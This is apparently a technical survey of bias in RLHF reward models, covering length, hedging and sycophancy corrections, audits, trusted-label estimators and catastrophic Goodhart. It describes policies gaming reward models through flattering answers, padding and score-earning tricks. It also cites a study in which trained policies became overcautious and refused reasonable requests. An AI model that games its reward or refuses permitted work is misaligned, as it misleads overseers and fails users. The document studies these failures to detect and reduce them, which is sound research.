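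The same method largely removed the reward models' bias against hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, stayed at 70.1%.

That accuracy figure does not reflect a change in the scale of the scores. In one Skywork reward model, the hedging correction reduced the average margin by which good responses outscored bad ones from 20.2 points to 5.2. Training a policy on the corrected scores at the same β would optimize it much less strongly, roughly as if the developers had quadrupled β.

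A partial correction for stated confidence sometimes worked better than a full one. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer itself. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.27 without a correction, 0.33 with half of the confidence direction removed and 0.10 with all of it removed. Skywork-Qwen-8B did best with the full correction, which raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times the direction reduced it to 0.01. The direction seems to encode both an undeserved preference for confidence and real information about when confidence is justified.

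### Biases that a single direction could not remove

Sycophancy was much harder to correct. On questions they could otherwise answer, the five reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction that separates agreement from disagreement and removed it. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, this cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions the reward model got wrong by itself, its agreement with users who suggested the right answer also fell, from 57% to 17%.

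After a linear correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of agreement with wrong suggestions on math problems rose from 76% to 89%, while its rate of agreement with helpful ones fell from 96% to 28%. The reward models do not seem to represent harmful and helpful agreement separately enough for a linear correction to remove only the harmful kind.

The researchers also found that reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models. In one case, the correlation between a response's score and how typical the response was of a Qwen model reached 0.37. They expect no single direction can remove this bias either, because style is entangled with content.

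### Retests on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues tested both length corrections with best-of-n selection. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each of the five reward models above chose one, with and without the corrections. Calibration reduced the correlation between score and length, as it was designed to do. Across all responses, the average absolute correlation for the five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

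But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, calibration slightly increased the average size of the correlation, from 0.103 to 0.116, while removing the length direction reduced it to 0.035.

The two measures can disagree because a pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to both a 100-word and a 200-word answer to a simple question, and 3 points to both a 300-word and a 400-word answer to a harder question. Length doesn't affect the scores within either question, but a line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation, but the longer answer to each question now scores 0.8 points lower than the shorter one. Developers could avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score and length before fitting the line.

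The next table shows the results on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. The win rates compare the responses chosen with a correction to those chosen without it, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | After removing direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
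| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the sign of the correlation for all three Skywork models. It significantly improved the chosen responses for two reward models and worsened them for two others. Removing the length direction improved the choices of four reward models by up to 4.4 points.

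Removing the direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B almost eliminated its length bias within prompts, but its choices got worse. Its mild preference for short responses may have been offsetting another bias, though the experiment didn't test this.

On grade-school math problems, where the researchers could check the answers, calibration had the opposite effect on length. All five reward models then favored longer responses, and four had a stronger length bias than before, whether they had originally favored long or short responses. Calibration lowered the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 61.2%. Most of the loss came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction instead raised the average to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%.

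These retests were not neutral, because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers and were comparing their own method with a rival. They found the length direction for AlpacaEval by contrasting the longest and shortest responses to the same prompt, which suits best-of-n selection, and they used one calibration setting for every reward model without tuning it. Most of the win rates are within two percentage points of 50%. The evidence that calibration can leave or create length bias within prompts is stronger than the evidence about how much this bias harms the chosen responses.

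### Learning the shape of the length effect

The number of points a reward model adds for each extra word can vary. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. They then alternate between training the small network for eight steps and training the reward model for eight steps to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions.

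The fitted curve rose steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped for the longest. A fixed penalty per word would correct too little for short responses and too much for long ones. The researchers compared their method with ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. ODIN assumes that the relationship between reward and length is linear.

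After the correction, the reward model was more accurate when people had preferred the shorter response and less accurate when they had preferred the longer one. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. The researchers do not consider this a loss of skill, because some of the original accuracy came from favoring longer responses. People preferred the longer response in 58% of the test comparisons, so a reward model that always ranked longer responses higher would be 58% accurate.

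Zhao and colleagues also used the corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons for DPO and to choose among eight responses. They report that it improved length-controlled win rates and made responses less verbose. The method may have a weakness, because training suppresses the correlation across a whole batch. If a batch mixes prompts, this is another pooled measure, although the human comparisons should limit any distortion because each is between responses to the same prompt.

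### Changing how much each comparison counts

Much of the bias comes from the preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of comparisons in open datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance. The paper's method keeps all the comparisons but weights some more heavily than others.

They train a reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. Across these versions, they calculate how the error on a benchmark varies with the error on each training comparison:

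effect of extra weight = −Cov(benchmark error, comparison's error − average training error)

If the versions of the reward model that fit a comparison well also do well on the benchmark, giving that comparison more weight should reduce the benchmark error. The researchers then solve for the comparison weights that should produce the changes they want, and retrain the reward model with them.

The researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers. The longer or more elaborately formatted answer is right in the easy comparisons and wrong in the hard ones. The researchers set targets of lower accuracy on the easy comparisons and higher accuracy on the hard ones, either overall (three targets) or separately for five subject areas (fifteen targets).

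| Training data | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17, so slightly more than a third of the bias remained. With fifteen targets, about two thirds remained, but overall accuracy on RM-Bench improved by 1.7 points. Accuracy fell in both cases on RewardBench 2, which is the more independent test because the weights were designed for RM-Bench.

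The three-target version also caused accuracy to collapse on safety-related prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training comparisons, confirmed it by removing their influence in an experiment, and used the finding to design the fifteen targets. The weights calculated for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters also reduced bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion.

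### Training on examples built from discovered biases

All the methods so far require developers to know which bias they are looking for, or to have a benchmark that measures it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to find biases. Given two responses, the model proposes reasons why the reward model scored one higher, such as a more polished tone. Another language model adds that property to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first response's score rises and the second's falls, and the explainer is trained on both passes and failures. For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%.

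A reward model called RM-Mistral-7B was biased toward responses that were padded, repeated the user's own details back to them, or added precise ranges of uncertainty to seem credible. To correct such biases, He and colleagues took pairs of responses that people had compared and rewrote the worse response in each pair to include one of these properties. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. As a control, they trained it on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model.

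| Reward model | Original | With ordinary data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

In the control, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. But it made all three reward models worse at resisting sycophantic responses, while the targeted data made two of them better. On a second test of bias, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data accounted for most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. On JudgeBench, a test of general accuracy, one reward model gained 1.7 points and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4.

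The rewritten response is always the worse one in its pair, so a reward model could learn to penalize the added property itself. That would be harmless for padding, but a reward model that penalizes every statement of uncertainty would encourage overconfidence.

### Length corrections and overoptimization

In 2024 experiments, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, but it did not prevent overoptimization, the fall in quality under strong optimization. Either the penalty left some of the length bias in place, or the policies were exploiting other errors as well.

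Results from reinforcement learning suggest that other errors play a part. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with a fixed length penalty. GPT-4's ratings of the policies still declined late in training. The policies had become too cautious and refused reasonable requests, which a length penalty does not prevent. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare the refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

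### Which results concern policies?

Huang et al. and Zhao et al. did train policies on corrected preferences, but with DPO on fixed sets of responses. In that setting, a correction matters only when it changes which response scores higher, and the policy cannot search for new responses that the corrected reward model overrates. The best-of-64 retests are more demanding because they select the highest-scoring responses, but all the candidates still come from a model that never trained against the reward model. The results above for reweighting and targeted examples are accuracies on reward model benchmarks, which don't measure how a policy would respond to the remaining bias.

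Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting two length corrections that Lamparth and colleagues retested themselves. Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough other biases to show that none had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a trained policy or of selected responses.

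Benchmarks can also fail to detect a real improvement. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on contrasting instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters found the policy trained with it significantly more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

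## How can the remaining error be measured, and what can trusted labels fix?

Benchmarks can miss harm as well as improvement. A corrected reward model can do well on every benchmark and still train a worse policy. To measure the remaining error, developers need to examine the policy's own outputs and have some labels they can trust.

### Four policies with the same audit

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of prompts and outputs can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it uses each output's true reward.

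Their proof uses outputs that vary in three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is quality alone. The reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of each feature, and the correction removes the points for length. The three features are independent in the audit distribution.

Developers then use this reward model with four different reference policies. In all four, confidence and quality are uncorrelated, but their correlations with length differ. The table shows the averages after training with and without the correction, at β = 1. The proof works for any small positive correlation between length and quality in policy C, and the table uses 0.1.

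| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Quality, without → with correction | Confidence, without → with correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | Successful correction |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
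| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same result in all four cases because it uses the same outputs and scores and does not depend on the reference policy. This applies to ranking accuracy, the correlation between score and length, and any other statistic developers could compute from the audit.

The corrected reward model leads to the same average quality and confidence in all four cases. The audit cannot show how good the policy would have been without the correction.

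The proof requires that the audited outputs come from somewhere other than the reference policy, as they usually do in public benchmarks. If the outputs do come from the reference policy and developers know β, developers can weight each output by exp(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. But this works only when the trained policy stays close to the reference policy. If the scores are normally distributed, n reweighted outputs are about as informative as n × exp(−2 × KL divergence) outputs from the trained policy. For 10,000 reweighted outputs, that is about 1,350 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and about three at 4 nats.

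### What it takes to tell the outcomes apart

A second theorem by Lamparth and colleagues gives a test that always identifies the outcome of a correction. Developers train one policy with the correction and one without it, then compare the true reward and every other spurious feature on the two policies' own outputs. The test works because the outcomes are defined by the changes in these quantities.

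To use this method, however, developers need to know the true reward, which the reward model was supposed to estimate, and have a complete list of spurious features. If they track only length, confidence and sycophancy, they can rule out substitution among those three, but the policy may have started to exploit something else. Testing more features makes false alarms more likely. If developers test 20 independent features at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

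As a practical minimum, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model with best-of-n or a short training run, using at least two reference policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, which ranking accuracy does not reflect. The judge that estimates true reward should not share the reward model's criteria. Otherwise it may repeat the reward model's errors, as the panel did in the rubric experiment when it had the rubric.

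None of the 30 published methods in their survey met this standard, and for five of them quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five balances the training data so that length no longer predicts which response people preferred. In the original study (Singhal et al., 2024), this lowered a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. When Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with this method, a GPT-4o judge preferred its responses 25% of the time and the alternative 45% of the time. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. This looks like overcorrection, but substitution is also possible because nobody measured other biases.

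Results for the same method can conflict, as they do for ODIN, the length correction with two separate outputs. The original paper found that ODIN produced better policies than an ordinary reward model at equal response length. Bu and colleagues found no advantage, with 28% wins and 31% losses. In a third test, by Kim and colleagues (2026), ODIN's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12%, compared with 19% for the uncorrected policy. The ODIN policy had also fallen below its own starting point of 17%, so the training run may have failed.

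Few of the surveyed works measured side effects in policies. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did, and found that their method made a policy refuse harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often. None of the works measured a policy's confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment. The standard is demanding, so this doesn't mean that most of the methods fail.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

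In experiments, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is often a weak guide to how well the policy trained against it performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy.

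How well a benchmark predicts overoptimization depends on its design. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs using 14 reward models for mathematics. For each reward model, they selected the best of up to 1,024 solutions and plotted the proxy reward and the true reward (whether the answer was right) against KL divergence. They measured overoptimization by dividing the area between the two curves by the area under the true reward curve, which gives zero for a perfect reward model. This table shows how much of the variation in that measure several designs explained for one of the two policies.

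| Right solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | Variation explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same version of GPT-4 | 18% |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | 41% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
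| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and skip many steps, while the GPT-4o versions average 407. A reward model can therefore pass or fail the test because of how it treats length, without judging the mathematics. The best designs used wrong answers from many models, which gives a reward model more chances to make the kind of mistake that optimization would find.

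With only 14 reward models, small differences between designs may be due to chance. Designs that tracked overoptimization more closely also did not always predict the trained policy's results better. One design with an r² of nearly 0.9 for overoptimization explained 74% of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, while another explained more than 83%. These figures come from comparing very different reward models. Versions of a single reward model before and after a correction differ much less, so the same test may not show which is better.

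*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models by having each pick the right response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling but predicted results in reinforcement learning less reliably. Performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so Malik and colleagues warn against just choosing the reward model with the highest score. This fits the first theorem, in which only the reference policy changes.

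The direct alternative is to train a policy with each reward model and test the policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025) calls this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues instead ran a cheaper version, described in LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They used each reward model to select from 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a small Llama model on the selections with DPO. People compared the trained models in 12,190 blind votes, or about 190 per pair. A win rate based on 190 votes has a margin of error of about 7 points, larger than most of the gains from debiasing.

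### Comparing a measure before and after people are paid on it

Economists who study incentives have a similar problem, because an employer usually cannot see workers gaming a performance measure. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, propose comparing how closely a measure tracks the organization's true goal before and after the organization starts rewarding workers for it. If workers find ways to raise the measure that don't serve the goal, the association should weaken. Courty and Marschke applied the test to data from a public-sector organization and found evidence of distortion.

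Developers could run the same test on a policy. Suppose 49.5% of the reference policy's answers are good, with a true reward and a score of 1 each. Another 49.5% are poor, and both their true reward and their score are 0. The last 1% use a trick that earns a score of 2 but has a true reward of 0. The correlation between score and true reward is 0.92, which looks excellent. After training at β = 0.25, 52% of the answers use the trick and the correlation is −0.93. The average score rises from 0.52 to 1.51, while the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.47.

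But the correlation can mislead in both directions. In the earlier example with separate points for length, confidence and quality, the correlation is 0.41 both before and after training, because training shifts the averages and leaves the spread unchanged. The test would not detect any gaming, although most of the optimization went into length. The correlation can also fall without any gaming. If a score is the true reward plus fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.40 as the share of right answers rises from 50% to 95%, because the answers then differ less in quality.

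The change in the average error is more informative. It equals the rise in the average score minus the rise in the average true reward, so it measures how much of the score's rise comes from reward model error. The average error grows from 0.02 to 1.04 in the example with the trick, but stays at zero with random noise.

### Estimating true reward from a small sample

To measure the average error, developers need trusted labels, such as careful judgments by experts, and these are expensive. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called prediction-powered inference that combines a few of these labels with many cheap scores:

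estimated true reward = average score on many outputs + average of (true reward − score) on the labeled outputs

The second term estimates the average error and removes it. Suppose a policy's answers score 0.80 on average over 10,000 outputs. Experts label another 400 and find that the scores are 0.15 too high on average, so the estimated true reward is 0.65. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors 0.3, the standard error is

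√(0.5²/10,000 + 0.3²/400) = 0.016

If the true rewards also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 400 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.025, and developers would need 1,000 labels to match the precision of the combined estimate. A worse reward model makes the combined estimate less precise but never biases it, as long as the labeled outputs are a random sample from the same policy.

Design-based supervised learning, introduced by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), corrects individual outcomes instead of the average. It was developed for social scientists who use language models to classify documents and then run regressions on the results. The researchers decide in advance how likely they are to label each item, then compute

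corrected value = score + (true value − score) / probability of labeling

for labeled items and keep the original score for the rest. For example, suppose an answer scores 0.9 but deserves 0.2, and the probability of labeling it is 5%. If experts label it, its corrected value is 0.9 − 0.7/0.05, or −13.1. If they don't, it stays at 0.9. The average over both possibilities is exactly 0.2.

The individual values are very noisy, but a regression on them is right on average, even if the errors are related to the explanatory variables. Because the probability of being labeled can differ between items, researchers can label suspicious ones more often. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are dangerous, and a filter flags 1,000 answers, including 80 of the dangerous ones. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about one dangerous answer. Labeling 500 of the flagged answers and 500 of the others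 would find about 40.

### A corrected average does not correct the training

Developers can use either method to estimate how good a policy is, but improving the policy is harder. If prediction-powered inference finds that the scores are 0.15 too high on average, subtracting 0.15 from every score has no effect on training, because training uses only the differences between outputs' scores. The error's effect on training depends on how it covaries with each direction in which the policy can move.

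Developers can apply the same idea to the policy gradient. They compute the gradient from the reward model's scores on many outputs, then use the labeled outputs to estimate how much the model's errors contributed and subtract that. The corrected gradient is right on average in every direction, provided that the labeled outputs are sampled from the current policy.

The earlier policy answered confidently half the time, and an undeserved point for confidence changed its gradient from −0.05 to +0.20. If developers have 400 trusted labels, half of them on confident answers, and the reward model's other errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, they can estimate the undeserved point with a standard error of 0.03. The corrected gradient is then −0.05, with a standard error of less than 0.01. But if only one answer in 100 is confident, about four of the labels fall on confident answers, and the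 standard error of the undeserved point rises to 0.15. If only one in 1,000 is confident, there is a 67% chance that the sample contains no confident answers.

A language model can also change in a vast number of ways. Suppose developers use n labels to estimate the bias toward each of k independent features, and subtract all k estimates from the scores. Even if they have listed every feature that matters, sampling noise leaves a new error with a variance of about

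(k/n) × variance of the errors that the features don't explain

With 400 labels, 100 features and unexplained errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the new error has a standard deviation of 0.15. A policy trained on the corrected scores can exploit this error like any other.

Because the loss from small errors grows with their variance, correcting a feature helps on average only if its bias is larger than the noise in the estimate of that bias. In this example, the threshold is 0.3/√400, or 0.015 points per standard deviation of the feature. Developers with few labels would therefore do better to correct only the large biases.

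### When the remaining bias is a product of two errors

The labels often come from a different policy than the one developers want to evaluate. They can then reweight the labeled outputs by how much more often the new policy produces them. The weights may be wrong too, for example if the labels come from an old dataset and nobody knows exactly which model wrote the responses. A doubly robust estimator combines the scores and the weights, and gives the right answer if either is correct:

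estimated true reward = average score under the new policy + average of weight × (true reward − score) on the labeled outputs

Its bias is the average, over the old policy's outputs, of

(error in the weight) × (true reward − score)

Suppose half of the old policy's answers flatter the user and 80% of the new policy's do. Flattering answers have a true reward of 0 but a score of 0.4, while the others correctly score 1. The new policy's true reward is 0.20, but its average score is 0.52. If developers mistakenly think that 75% of its answers are flattering and reweight the labels accordingly, without using the scores, they estimate its true reward at 0.25. Combining the scores with the same faulty weights gives an estimate of 0.22.

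The bias has fallen from 0.32 to 0.02. Halving the reward model's error halves the remaining bias, and halving the error in the weights too cuts it to a quarter. Two partial corrections can work well together if they reduce different kinds of error.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use double robustness to train on preferences. They first train an auxiliary model to predict which response people will prefer. It can be more flexible than a Bradley-Terry reward model and can represent, for example, people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They then fit the ordinary reward model or policy by minimizing

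loss on labeled pairs − predicted loss on the same pairs + predicted loss on new pairs from the reference policy

where the auxiliary model supplies the predictions. If the reference policy is known, the last two terms cancel on average, and the result is the ordinary loss with less noise. If the auxiliary model is accurate, the first two terms cancel on average, and the third gives the right answer even if developers are wrong about the reference policy.

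On a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, 77% to 81% of the responses from policies trained this way were preferred to those from existing methods. Ye and colleagues also prove that the method reduces the expected loss in true reward when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. This reduction comes entirely from less random variation. With unlimited data, their method and the ordinary one would produce the same imperfect reward model, so their method does not remove the systematic error that comes from using too simple a model. It also does not remove a bias that the labelers share, because it treats their preferences as the truth.

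### Why the labels have to be renewed

Trusted labels become less useful as the policy moves away from the outputs that people labeled. In the trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, labels on the original model's answers did little good because few of the labeled answers were wrong, and reweighting cannot make up for missing labels.

The formula for reweighted outputs gives a rough idea of how fast labels on the reference policy's outputs lose value as the trained policy moves away from it. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, 400 of these labels are worth about 54 labels on the trained policy's outputs. They are worth about 7 at 2 nats and less than one at 4 nats. At 8 nats, it would take about 9 million labels on the reference policy's outputs to replace one on the trained policy's.

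Relabeling during training helps a lot. Under the same normal model, if developers relabel after each of four equal steps on the way to 8 nats, the policy never moves more than 0.5 nats from the one they last labeled, and the latest labels keep at least 37% of their value. Real policies can change more abruptly, for example by discovering a trick that the reference policy never used, so developers may need to relabel more often than this.

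Developers should add new labels to the old ones instead of replacing them. If a reward model is trained only on the policy's latest outputs, its scores for earlier kinds of answers may drift, and the policy could return to a fault that developers had already corrected.

Some methods update the reward model during training without new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper's method feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model as training proceeds. These activations looked clearly different between eight responses that exploited a reward model and eight normal ones. Sixteen responses are little evidence, but this signal could help developers choose which outputs to label. It can't replace the labels, because activations may also change when the policy really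 improves.

There is little published evidence on what regular relabeling costs in a full training run, but the measurements above give some idea of the scale. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 generated solutions to measure overoptimization for one reward model, but these were mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Where people have to judge, labels are the main expense. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement in win rate from 50% to 52% requires about 4,900 comparisons. If an automated judge is as informative as the reward model in the 400-label example, prediction-powered inference would reduce this to about 2,000 trusted comparisons and 49,000 automated ones. Developers would have to repeat this labeling for each correction they test and each time the policy has moved too far from the last labels.

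## Can limits on optimization contain the errors that remain?

New labels can correct only the errors that someone has looked for. To contain the rest, developers can limit optimization by raising the KL penalty, drawing fewer candidates or stopping training sooner. Developers can set these limits without knowing which outputs the reward model overrates, but the limits also keep the policy away from unusual outputs that deserve their high scores. Whether a limit works at all depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

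### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution of errors heavy-tailed if

exp(ax) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every a > 0

Reward model errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and fewer than one output in 10²² would have an error above ten standard deviations. Errors that exceed x points with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, are heavy-tailed. One output in 1,000 would then have an error above ten points, and one in a billion would have an error above 1,000 points.

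A KL penalty works well if errors are independent of the true reward and have tails as thin as a normal distribution's. At a fixed β, the average true reward is then the same as it would be without errors, as in the earlier example with normal errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β falls.

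With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues take all outputs that score above a high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. The average score rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores above t. The KL divergence is at most about

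(c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t))

When the errors have a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows this for the 1/x³ errors with c = 10, ignoring the true reward, which is small by comparison. It also includes the chi-squared divergence, χ², for later use.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t, before → after | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) | χ² |
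|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million → 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion → 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ → 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The policy hardly differs from the reference policy, so a light-tailed true reward cannot average noticeably more than it did before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Raising β does not help, because the average of exp(score/β) is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

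The same problem can also arise outside KL-based methods, such as when developers keep only outputs that score above a threshold and keep raising that threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the remaining outputs falls back to the reference policy's average. An extremely high score is then almost always due to an extreme error, whereas with independent normal errors it is also partly due to quality.

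The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about implementations that adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target. To make its rare overrated outputs more extreme while staying near that target, a policy has to reduce its divergence in other ways, and it loses less score by lowering the quality of its other outputs than by producing the overrated ones less often.

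### Shrinking the errors or capping the score

Multiplying a heavy-tailed error by a positive constant leaves it heavy-tailed. If developers shrink every error to a fraction s of its size, the new error exceeds x whenever the old one exceeded x/s, so the definition of heavy-tailed still holds for every a. Even after a correction that removes 99% of every error, a larger c and a higher threshold produce the same gain in score with almost no KL divergence.

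Shrinking the errors delays the problem in best-of-n sampling, but not by much if they follow the 1/x³ distribution. If developers halve every error, the largest error in 800 draws is on average as big as the largest in 100 draws was before. With normal errors, it takes about two million draws to reach that size again.

An exponential tail is the boundary case. If independent errors exceed x with probability exp(−x/b), the KL-penalized objective has a maximum only when β is larger than b. Halving the errors halves b, so developers can safely halve β too.

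Removing a single bias from a reward model helps with the tail of its error only if that bias was the heavy-tailed part. For example, correcting for length does not fix a rare string of symbols that scores in the thousands.

Capping the score changes the tail. If the score lies between 0 and 10, a policy can raise its average by at most 10 × √(KL/2), according to Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. At 0.02 nats, the maximum increase is one point, instead of the 15 in the table.

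The cap has drawbacks too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose true reward is heavy-tailed because a few trades produce huge gains or losses. If developers clip its reward, the reward no longer reflects how large those gains and losses are. A cap also leaves every error below it in place, so an answer that deserves 0 points but scores 9 will still beat an honest answer that scores 8.

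### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

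Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring one was only about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.026 points and its KL divergence from the Llama model by 13 nats.

These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not currently a danger for such models. But 16,000 samples would probably miss errors that affect one output in a million, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, although the researchers think light-tailed scores are unlikely to hide heavy-tailed errors.

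Light-tailed errors can also make optimization unsafe. Quality fell under strong optimization in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the reward model misscores only outputs whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average. To their scores it adds normally distributed errors with twice the standard deviation of quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the very highest scores go to those mediocre outputs, so strong selection never yields quality much more than one standard deviation above average.

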